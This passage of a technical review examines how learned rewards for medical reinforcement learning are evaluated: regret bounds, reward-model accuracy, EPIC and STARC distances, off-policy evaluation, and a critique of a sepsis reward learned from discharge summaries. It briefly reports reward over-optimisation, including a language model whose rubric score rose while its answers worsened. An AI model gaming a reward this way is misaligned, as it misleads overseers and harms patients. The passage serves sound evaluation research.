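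Low error guarantees low regret if every dose is common enough in the records. If each dose makes up at least a share c of the records, the regret of a single decision can't exceed the average error divided by c. Here that limit is 0.16/0.01 = 16. If only one patient in 1,000 receives the rarest dose, the average error falls to 0.016, but the limit is still 0.016/0.001 = 16. For a whole course of treatment, the records must also cover the conditions patients would reach under the new policy.

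*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a related result for single decisions and rewards fitted to preference pairs by maximum likelihood. The fitted weights converge on the true ones, but only under a measure of error that discounts differences rarely seen in the data, so the policy that maximises the fitted reward can still fail.

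The paper's remedy is pessimism, which lowers each estimated reward according to its uncertainty. Suppose the very high dose has an estimated reward of 6 with a standard error of 4, and the usual dose 5 with a standard error of 0.2. Subtracting two standard errors gives −2 and 4.6, so the policy chooses the usual dose. But pessimism also steers the policy away from good treatments that doctors have seldom tried. It works only if the standard error reflects the estimate's actual error, and confounding can make a wrong estimate look precise.

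### When the learned score rises and the true score falls

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts regret for language models. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the "true" reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared how much a policy's "true" reward score improved when it was trained on the learned reward and when it was trained on the "true" reward. If the score starts at 2 and rises to 3.5 with the learned reward and 5 with the "true" reward, the policy trained on the learned reward has achieved half the possible improvement.

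Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share when the system wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the researchers trained the language model itself, which optimises the reward more aggressively. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different results. Random label flips are also a milder error than confounding by indication, which pushes many labels in the same direction, so accuracy may be a worse guide in a hospital.

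The choice of test pairs also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a fixed benchmark can mislead, because training applies the reward to new answers from the current policy. Wen and colleagues found that drawing test answers from the model being trained did not consistently improve predictions of the trained policy's performance, and that the quality of the answers mattered more. For trained models, the most informative pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one. A clinical test that only compared obviously good treatments with obviously bad ones would miss the comparisons a trained policy depends on.

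An over-optimisation curve shows the learned and true scores as training continues. Suppose a learned reward rises by 0.1 for every 1 mmHg increase in mean blood pressure, but the true reward peaks at 75 mmHg.

| Average pressure under the policy | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 65 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 85 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 95 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Training should stop at 75, but nothing in the learned score marks that point.

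Random noise alone would not usually produce this fall in the true score. If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the true score still rises, by half as much as the learned score when the reward is 75% accurate and by about 90% as much when it is 90% accurate. A falling true score suggests that the reward has a systematic fault, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

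The clearest medical evidence comes from a language model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised the model's rubric score while the appropriateness of its answers fell by about half. The researchers detected this drop with a second set of criteria not used in training. A simulator can provide such a measure for treatment policies, but errors in the simulator limit what it can detect.

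### Distances between reward functions

Testing a reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves takes a lot of computation, and the result can be misleading. The training may fail even though the reward is sound, or a faulty reward may produce good behaviour for a while. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and a system that has learned to prefer A to C to B. The system chooses correctly while A is available, but otherwise picks C, the user's last choice. In a hospital, a drug shortage could expose such a fault.

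They proposed comparing the rewards directly, with a measure called EPIC. It first removes potential-based shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for a random treatment in state s followed by a random next state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The standardised reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same C. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, which ignores their scale, and converts it into a distance:

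D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most 16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance between the learned and true rewards and γ is the discount factor. K is large if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the comparison data. The guarantee covers new environments, but it is loose. With K = 10, γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the bound is 160 times the typical reward, while earning that reward at every step forever would give a discounted return of only 100 times its size. The proof is more useful for showing that regret falls to zero as the distance does than for certifying a particular reward.

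The choice of comparison data can completely hide a fault in a reward. For a maze task, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matched the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. On data from an expert, its estimated distance from the true reward was 0.00005, no larger than the estimate when the true reward was compared with itself. On a mixture of expert and random movement, the distance was 0.40. Policies trained on this reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. Hospital records resemble the expert's data, since doctors rarely choose treatments at random.

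The same experiments raise a doubt about adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method used to learn the hypotension rewards of Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez and of Chang and colleagues. In the maze, policies trained alongside two rewards learned this way earned −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. A sensible policy from the original training run is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

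EPIC also needs rewards for steps that never happen, such as a severely ill patient going straight home. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for these steps because its training data included none. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of data that contain few of the possible steps, as hospital records usually do.

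Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that take account of how patients actually move between states. One version replaces each reward with

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the expected return under some fixed policy and the average runs over the treatment's possible results. If the fixed policy is current practice, c shows how much better or worse a treatment is than usual care for that patient. The calculation removes shaping, and it also ignores how a reward divides its value among a treatment's possible results. In the earlier example of a drug that helps half of patients, rewards of +10 for recovery and −10 for relapse become equivalent to 0 and 0. At a hospital where 80% recover, the analyst must repeat the calculation, and the two are no longer equivalent.

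The next steps divide each standardised reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the two rescaled rewards. In the three-dose example, standardising with a fixed policy that picks doses at random gives 4.3, 5.3 and −9.7 for the true reward and −1, 0 and 1 for the learned reward. After rescaling, the two rewards are 1.92 apart on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. By this measure, the reward that predicted 95% of choices is almost the opposite of the true one, because the distance counts all three doses equally, however rare they are.

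Skalse and colleagues proved that worst-case regret, measured against the gap between the best and worst policies, is low if and only if a distance of this kind is small. The proof covers any two policies, not only the best ones, but assumes a finite number of states and treatments. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are rougher. In a simulated robot task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates could therefore rank these rewards by their distance from the true one, but could not confirm that a reward matched it.

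All of these distances require a reference reward that the analyst already trusts. A simulator has one, but a clinic would not need to learn a reward if it already had one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. But in medicine, rewards fitted to confounded records could be similar because they share the same error.

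### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under a new policy from records of patients treated under the old one. The commonest approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the new policy's choices. For a patient with treatments a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight is

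w = Π [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)]

where each fraction divides the new policy's probability of giving that treatment by the clinicians' probability, and Π means multiplying over all time steps. The policy's estimated value is Σ(w × return) / Σw. A useful companion figure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which shows roughly how many equally weighted patients would give an equally precise estimate.

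The earlier dose example shows the calculation for one step. Doctors gave the high dose to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so to evaluate a policy of giving it to everyone, the analyst weights each severe patient on that dose by 1.25 and each mild one by 5. The estimated rate of good outcomes is 67.5%, as in the earlier adjustment, with an effective sample size of 64. If the database omits severity, every patient on the high dose gets a weight of 2. The estimate then falls to 51% and the effective sample size rises to 100, so the biased estimate looks more reliable than the correct one.

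When stays are long, very few patients have any weight. Suppose a policy names one treatment each hour, and clinicians choose that treatment 70% of the time. After ten hours, only about 28 in 1,000 patients (0.7¹⁰) have received the policy's treatment throughout. After 24 hours, it is about one in 5,200. The remaining weights can also be very uneven. If 27 of the 28 patients have a weight of 10 and one has a weight of 270, the effective sample size is 3.9, and that one patient's survival or death accounts for half of the estimate. Large weights go to patients who received treatments that clinicians rarely choose for people in their condition, and these patients may be unusual in ways the records don't show.

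Other estimators predict outcomes with a model or combine a model with weighting. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting results from at least two kinds of estimator where feasible, but warns that they still depend on their shared assumptions even when they agree.

Evaluating a policy with the reward that trained it can also hide flaws in that reward. If the reward gives a bonus for missing lactate values, it will favour a policy that orders fewer tests, and off-policy evaluation with the same reward will show an improvement. This may be an accurate estimate of the learned reward, but it doesn't measure whether patients do better. It is better to evaluate the policy on recorded survival and side effects, and to combine these using exchange rates that a panel has set separately.

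Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tried a partial solution in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. They used 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients from a Dutch database to train policies for setting a ventilator's oxygen concentration and PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The reward combined short-term changes in gas exchange with a final score for death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Nobody knew the right balance between these two parts, so they trained policies under six weightings and evaluated each policy under the five it had not been trained on.

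Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under their own weighting, and 44% of those failed under the others. The test removes policies that depend on one arbitrary weight. But all six rewards have the same components, so the test would miss a fault in any of them. Length of stay, for example, stood in for quality of life because the database had little information on patients after discharge. Choosing the best of 138,240 policies by their scores on about 335 test admissions is also a form of optimisation, so some of those chosen probably scored well by luck.

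### What clinicians find when they inspect a policy

Roggeveen and colleagues also looked at what their best policies did. One model was among the top 10% and had passed the evaluation under every weighting. But when the researchers plotted its values for each setting, they found that it gave unusually low values to a PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen. They considered this serious enough to rule out clinical use.

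They also proposed delta-Q, the model's value for its own recommendation minus its value for the doctor's choice. It can flag cases where the model and the doctor strongly disagree. But delta-Q is never negative for a policy that always picks the treatment with the highest value, so a positive delta-Q is not evidence that the doctor was wrong. Another safeguard limits the policy to one step up or down from the current ventilator settings. This prevents sudden changes, but it sometimes rules out a large change that a patient needs.

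A policy with thousands of possible states is too large for anyone to read. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the task smaller by asking for recommendations only where doctors already disagree. They used data from 15,653 intensive care stays.

1. Learn which patients count as similar, using the measurements that best predict treatment and others that clinicians consider important.
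2. Find moments of low blood pressure at which similar patients received different treatments.
3. Group these moments into "decision regions", and split any region that mixes clearly different patients.
4. Find the best policy for the regions, and follow usual practice everywhere else.

The result was 19 regions with four options in each: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The whole policy fits on a page. Having so few regions also helps with off-policy evaluation, because the new policy differs from current practice at fewer points. The effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and a few hundred at most in earlier attempts on the same data. The researchers split any region that patients often left and soon returned to, because a policy could otherwise exploit the loop to put off a death indefinitely.

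One study trained policies on three rewards, based on survival, the risk of death and mean blood pressure, to show how the choice of reward changes treatment. For patients with borderline low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring measurements, the policy trained on the pressure reward recommended vasopressors, which doctors also tended to give. The other two policies recommended no treatment. A clinician who thinks doctors give vasopressors to these patients to correct the reading, rather than because the patients need them, has a reason to distrust the pressure reward.

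Other recommendations were more worrying. For patients with the lowest blood pressure, the pressure and risk-of-death rewards both recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients mostly had poor outcomes whatever doctors did, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. For patients who had already received a lot of fluids and vasopressors, the policies recommended more of both, although doctors may have held back for fear of fluid entering the lungs.

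Inspection can show that a recommendation is odd, but often not whether the policy or the doctor is right. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy. The notes contained plans, such as reducing a drug when tolerated, but gave no reasons for particular choices. A recommendation that looks sensible may also be wrong, and inspectors are less likely to question it. Zhang and colleagues present the policies as suggestions for further study rather than as treatment advice.

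### From retrospective analysis to trials

Zhao arranges these kinds of evidence in six stages, each of which depends on the ones before it.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the real decision? | Review of the states, treatments and reward by those affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for confounding, missing data and rare treatments |
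| Estimation | Would the policy improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates with their uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other reward weights, patient groups and assumptions |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Silent trials, then controlled use |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Checks for changes in patients, practice and outcomes |

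The scheme is one researcher's synthesis of selected literature, and nobody has shown that following it leads to better systems. Still, its main practical requirement, that every study name the highest stage it has reached, is easy to defend. The hypotension and ventilation studies both stop at stress testing, so neither shows that its policy would help a patient.

Two of Zhao's points apply directly to rewards. First, if small changes to the weights lead to very different treatment, the reward has a problem, and researchers should not simply pick the policy with the best score. Second, a treatment that must never be given should be forbidden by a fixed rule rather than discouraged by a large penalty, because enough reward elsewhere can offset the penalty. The simulated cancer reward that subtracted 60 points for a death had this weakness.

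In a silent trial, the system makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. This can reveal missing data, unsafe suggestions and patients unlike those in the records. It cannot show whether the recommendations improve outcomes, because the patients still receive ordinary care. Once doctors see the recommendations, they will follow some, change some and ignore others, so a trial at that stage tests the doctors and the system together. Its main outcome should be survival, side effects or something else that patients value. If the main outcome were the learned reward instead, the system could succeed in the trial by raising that score while patients got worse.

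## A full check of one reward: sepsis treatment learned from discharge summaries

A hospital deciding whether a learned reward deserves a trial has to start with the checks the developers have already run. Tan, See and Feng (2026) ran many on the sepsis reward they learned from graded discharge summaries. Their paper, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Sequential Treatment Decision-Making*, includes their scoring instructions and full regression tables, so outsiders can examine each step.

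### From discharge summaries to doses

The records come from MIMIC-IV, which covers intensive care from 2008 to 2019 at the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. Tan and colleagues used 25,370 stays of patients with sepsis, 15.3% of whom died in hospital. They kept at most 72 hours of each stay, from 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after it, and divided this into four-hour steps. The procedure then has four stages.

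1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each discharge summary and scores the stay from 1 to 5. It also gives a relevance score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the summary describes the treatment of sepsis in detail.
2. A program pairs stays with different scores, and the higher score wins.
3. A neural network takes 48 variables and one of 25 dose combinations (five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor) and outputs a reward for each step. Training adjusts the network until winners tend to have higher returns than losers.
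4. The researchers squeeze each step's reward into the range from −1 to 1 and train a policy on it, with a penalty that discourages doses rarely seen in the records.

The third stage modifies the Bradley–Terry fit. If stay 1 beat stay 2 by a score gap of Δ, and their relevance scores are c₁ and c₂, the pair adds this to the loss:

Δ × c₁ × c₂ × log[1 + exp(m₀ + αΔ − (R₁ − R₂))]

R₁ and R₂ are the two returns, and m₀ and α are constants. Without the constants and the weight in front, this would be the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The constants make the network push two returns further apart when the scores differ more. The weight gives clear cases more influence. A pair scored 5 and 1 with relevances of 0.9 has a weight of 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, while a pair scored 5 and 4 with relevances of 0.7 has a weight of 0.49.

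The squeezing in the fourth stage can change which stay has the higher total reward. Suppose one patient's stay has raw rewards of −3 and 0 over two steps, and another's has −1.2 and −1.2. The raw totals are −3 and −2.4, so the second stay ranks higher. If the squeeze is a plain hyperbolic tangent, the totals become −1.00 and −1.67, and the first stay ranks higher. Tan and colleagues note that the squeeze preserves order, but this is true only of single steps, and the preference pairs compared whole stays.

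### Agreement with clinicians, and the values in the scale

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The language model's scores agreed with theirs almost as closely as the clinicians' scores agreed with each other. The average weighted kappa was 0.910 for the model and 0.917 between clinicians, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Exact agreement was 72% for the model and 74% between clinicians. When the researchers ran the scoring again, the model gave the same score 92% of the time.

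This is good evidence that replacing a clinician with the model adds little error. But this version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. Most summaries also make it obvious whether the patient died. The clinicians and the model could therefore reach a high kappa while often disagreeing over scores of 4 and 5, which cover most of the patients.

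Agreement between the model and clinicians was weaker on relevance, with a kappa of 0.661, compared with 0.684 between clinicians. The paper's one excerpt from a discharge summary shows why relevance is hard to judge. The patient arrived with low blood pressure and low blood sugar, briefly needed a vasopressor, and had two stents placed in his coronary arteries. The excerpt doesn't mention an infection, yet the model gave the case a relevance of 0.82. The model's rationale for the outcome score of 4 included the success of the stents, which had nothing to do with the choice of fluids or vasopressors.

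A reader can apply a scale correctly even if the scale ranks outcomes wrongly. The scoring instructions define it as follows.

| Score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Abrupt or early death, with elements that doctors might have changed |
| 2 | Prolonged, expected death from overwhelming illness or poor prior health |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, or a move to hospice or comfort care |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
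| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

Ranking a prolonged death above an abrupt one makes sense in an audit of care, where a sudden death may point to a missed opportunity. The ranking is contestable as a statement of what patients want, because some people would rather die quickly than after weeks on machines. It also depends partly on the patient's health before treatment, since metastatic cancer or frailty on arrival counts towards a score of 2 regardless of what the doctors did.

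Hospice is even harder to score. A patient who chose comfort care may have received the care she wanted, but the instructions strongly favour a 3. This ranks hospice above death when the researchers train the reward, but their evaluation of the policy ranks the two equally. It uses a discharge score that runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 7 for going home, and both hospice and death get a 0.

The even spacing of scores in the loss is another value judgment. If pairs one point apart are allowed and relevance is equal, the difference between two kinds of death has the same weight and margin as the difference between a prolonged death and survival. These gaps largely determine how the reward trades off one outcome against another, and Tan and colleagues do not report asking patients or clinicians whether the gaps are right. Neither the scoring instructions nor the 48 variables include cost.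 The language model is given the length of the intensive care stay, but only as context.

### Correlations in Boston and Amsterdam

To test the learned reward, Tan and colleagues compared it with outcomes that the language model had not scored. One was organ-support-free days, the number of days in the first week when the patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. They then refitted the reward on the Boston data, using the variables that both databases record, and applied this version to 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The table gives rank correlations.

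| Outcome | Boston, learned reward | Boston, mortality-only reward | Amsterdam, learned reward | Amsterdam, mortality-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Organ-support-free days | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The mortality-only reward has an unfair advantage in the first row because its designers built it from the record of who died. Xu and colleagues left rewards containing mortality out of a similar comparison to keep it fair. The correlation of −0.64 is better read as about the strongest that any reward could reach. If 15.3% of patients die and a reward ranks all of them below every survivor, with no ties, the rank correlation is −√(3 × 0.153 × 0.847) = −0.62. Ties can make it slightly stronger.

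By the same arithmetic, −0.57 means that a randomly chosen survivor outscored a randomly chosen patient who died about 95% of the time. That is impressive for a reward that uses at most 72 hours of a stay, since the median stay in intensive care was 97 hours for those who died. It is also high enough to justify checking whether any input reveals the outcome. The correlation in Amsterdam is stronger partly because the death rate there is higher, at 22%, which raises the maximum possible size of the correlation to about 0.72.

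In the second row, the learned reward and the outcome partly measure the same thing. The reward network's inputs include the vasopressor dose and whether the patient is on a ventilator, and the outcome, organ-support-free days, counts days without either. A network that simply scored patients on organ support lower would do well on this test. The mortality-only reward has no such inputs, so its lower correlation doesn't show that it is a worse guide to recovery.

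As a control, the researchers shuffled the scores between patients and fitted the reward again. In Amsterdam, its correlations with all five outcomes then fell to between −0.06 and 0.06, so the original correlations depend on the real scores and are not an artefact of the network or the fitting. But a reward that measured only how ill patients were would also pass this test, as it would any test that shuffles scores across all patients.

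Such a reward would also transfer well to Amsterdam, because very ill patients do badly in both cities. The transfer is a strong result for a measure of how patients are faring, but choosing a dose also requires knowing how the same patient would fare on a different dose.

### Dose plots and feature importance

Tan and colleagues plotted the reward for all 25 dose combinations in three groups of patients. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the reward fell steadily as either dose rose. For those with a score above 15, moderate treatment earned a higher reward than minimal treatment. An intensivist would probably find this pattern sensible.

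It could also come from confounding by indication. When a patient with a low SOFA score receives a large dose, the doctor has often noticed something worrying that the score doesn't capture. Such patients do worse on average, so the network would learn to penalise large doses at low scores even if the doses helped. Patients with a very high score and little treatment may include some whose doctors had stopped trying to cure them. That alone could make moderate treatment look better than minimal treatment.

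Earlier sepsis systems had this problem. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that it biased the learned policies against aggressive treatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found that learned policies recommended minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Almost no such patients had gone untreated, so the data contained no evidence that leaving them untreated was dangerous. Tan and colleagues' policy does better here, since it moves towards moderate fluids and selective vasopressor use in sicker patients.

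The feature importance analysis is weaker evidence than it appears. Tan and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict the doses that clinicians or the learned policy chose. They then shuffled one variable at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened. Urine output, SOFA score and time since the onset of sepsis were important for predicting both sets of doses. They take this as a sign that the policy relies on meaningful physiology rather than spurious correlations. But the random forests imitate the policy, and this analysis does not cover the separate reward network used to train it. A reward that had only learned to equate large doses with severe illness could lead to the same important variables.

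### Distance from the clinicians' doses

The main evidence for the policy is a regression. At each step, the researchers measure how many levels the clinician's doses were from the policy's. If the policy recommends level 1 for fluids and no vasopressor, and the doctor gives level 3 and level 2, the distance is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. They average this over the stay, standardise it and fit

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × distance + adjustments for the patient's condition

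The researchers used a logistic model for death. If patients did worse the further their doctors departed from the policy, the researchers counted this in the policy's favour. They also trained policies on three other rewards with the same algorithm, and added one policy that chose doses at random. NEWS2 is an early warning score based on vital signs.

| Change per standard deviation of distance | Learned reward | SOFA and lactate | Mortality only | NEWS2 | Random |
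|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.31 | −0.01 |
| Organ-support-free days | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.4 | +5.1 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Discharge score | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | +61 | +17 | +18 | +32 | +15 |
| Vasopressor per step (mcg) | +4.9 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

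Tan and colleagues conclude that their policy matches the others on mortality, is more closely tied to recovery, and achieves good outcomes with less treatment. One real merit of their method is that it doesn't use the learned reward to judge the policy trained on it. They say they avoided off-policy evaluation because each policy has a different reward, but they could have estimated survival under every policy.

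Sepsis researchers have long plotted mortality against distance from a policy. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) treated low mortality at zero distance as a sign that its policy was valid, and *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024), an earlier paper by Tan and others, described a U- or V-shaped curve as the ideal. Gottesman and colleagues had already tested this reasoning in 2018 by drawing the curve for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy that never treated anyone. All three curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Riachi and colleagues also warn against treating the curve as evidence for a policy.

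The 2026 regression improves on those plots by adjusting for age, other illnesses, ventilation and three measures of severity. It also counts dose levels instead of raw amounts, which avoids an artefact that Gottesman and colleagues traced to a few very large doses. The criticism below is an inference from the study's definitions and tables. Neither Tan and colleagues nor their critics have published it.

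If a policy recommends no treatment, the distance from it is the size of the dose the doctor gave. Suppose that a drug has no effect. Mildly ill patients receive level 1 and 10% of them die, while severely ill patients receive level 3 and 40% die. Their distances from a policy that never treats are 1 and 3, so greater distance goes with more deaths. If the policy always gives level 4 instead, the distances are 3 and 1, and greater distance goes with fewer deaths. Without an adjustment for severity, the regression would rate the first policy above the second, although neither helps patients.

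The learned policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, but it does not always recommend low doses, so distance from it is only partly a measure of dose. Four of the six outcomes in the table are defined at least partly by treatment. Two are the doses themselves, organ-support-free days exclude any time on vasopressors, and the study's definition of shock includes any step with a vasopressor. A policy that recommends less treatment than the others would therefore tend to have the steepest slopes on these four outcomes, whatever its effect on patients.

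Neither mortality nor the discharge score counts treatment. The learned reward has no advantage on mortality, but its policy leads on the discharge score, at −0.47 against −0.38 for the nearest rival. This is its most persuasive advantage, though the language model was also given where patients went after discharge when it scored the summaries.

Adjusting for severity would solve the problem in the invented example, but the study adjusts only for patients' characteristics at the start. Two patients may begin with the same SOFA score and lactate. One recovers within hours and comes off vasopressors, while the other deteriorates and needs high doses for two days. The regression treats them as equally ill and attributes their different outcomes partly to their treatment's distance from the policy.

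The published coefficients suggest that distance partly reflects severity. In the model for organ-support-free days, the coefficient on the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) is −0.74 when distance is measured from the random policy and −0.26 when it is measured from the learned policy. This large a change means that distance from the learned policy is strongly correlated with how unstable patients were at the start. It is probably also correlated with later deterioration, which none of the adjustments covers. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of feeding in intensive care, used a similar regression and raised the possibility that patients close to the policy were less ill.

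*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) reports this pattern for two sedation policies. Mortality was lower when clinicians agreed more closely with the lower-dosing policy, and higher when they agreed more closely with the higher-dosing one. Lower doses may be safer, but the same result would appear if healthier patients needed less sedation.

Tan and colleagues report no comparison with a policy that always gives a low dose. Their random policy is meant to show that an arbitrary set of recommendations wouldn't produce the same associations, and they describe its results as weak or inconsistent. But two of its coefficients are far from zero and have the opposite sign to the others. Departing from random doses was associated with 0.21 more organ-support-free days and 4.2 fewer hours of shock.

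Dose can explain this reversal. A random policy that picks all 25 dose combinations equally often is on average 3.2 levels away from a doctor who gives nothing, but only 1.9 from a doctor who gives the middle level of both drugs. So the care of lightly treated patients, who are mostly healthier, is further from the random policy than the care of moderately treated ones. In Amsterdam, distance from the random policy was also associated with higher mortality (+0.24, compared with +0.31 for the NEWS2 policy), so even a policy that ignores the patient can produce a sizeable coefficient.

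An always-low-dose policy would be a much better control, because it ignores the patient but, like the learned policy, favours low doses. If its coefficients were as large as the learned policy's, the regression would be no evidence for the learned reward. If they were much smaller, the difference would be due to how the learned policy adapts doses to patients. Developers can also show that their policy differs from giving no treatment. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), by the team behind Komorowski's sepsis system, defended the system by pointing out that it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. That defence is harder to make for a policy whose main attraction is using less treatment.

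Tan and colleagues describe the associations as evidence of clinical alignment, not of an optimal policy, and acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients may remain. They also say that clinical notes vary in quality, that the language model may reproduce biases in them, and that requiring a discharge summary may favour well-documented stays.

### Further tests, in order of cost

The cheapest tests need only the existing data and code, while the last ones need patients.

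1. **Constant policies.** Run the same regression for policies that never treat, always give the lowest dose or always give a middle dose. This requires no training and would show how much of the −0.84 days and +7.8 hours comes from dose alone.
2. **Leaks and shuffles within severity groups.** Check whether any input reveals the outcome, then repeat the shuffled-score control within severity groups to see how much of the reward's correlation with outcomes comes from severity alone.
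3. **A reward without doses.** Fit the reward to patients' measurements alone, so that it can't penalise a drug directly, and train a new policy. A large change in the recommended doses would mean that the original policy depended on that penalty.
4. **Other values.** Score the summaries again with abrupt and prolonged deaths ranked equally, and with hospice judged by whether the patient chose it. Then count how many recommended doses change. If few do, the dispute over values matters little for fluids and vasopressors.
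5. **Severity over time.** Adjust for each patient's condition before every dose, and estimate survival under all the policies. This takes more expertise and may be inconclusive. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, doctors followed the learned policy throughout for an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients.
6. **New judgments.** Give intensivists records that stop at the moment of decision, with the outcome hidden, and ask which dose they would choose. Separately, ask survivors of sepsis and bereaved families to rank the outcomes on the scale. Recruiting them would take months, but it would test the reward's medical judgment apart from its values.
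7. **Trials.** Run a silent trial, then randomise patients to care with or without the policy's advice. Only randomisation breaks the link between dose and severity, including the severity that nobody recorded.
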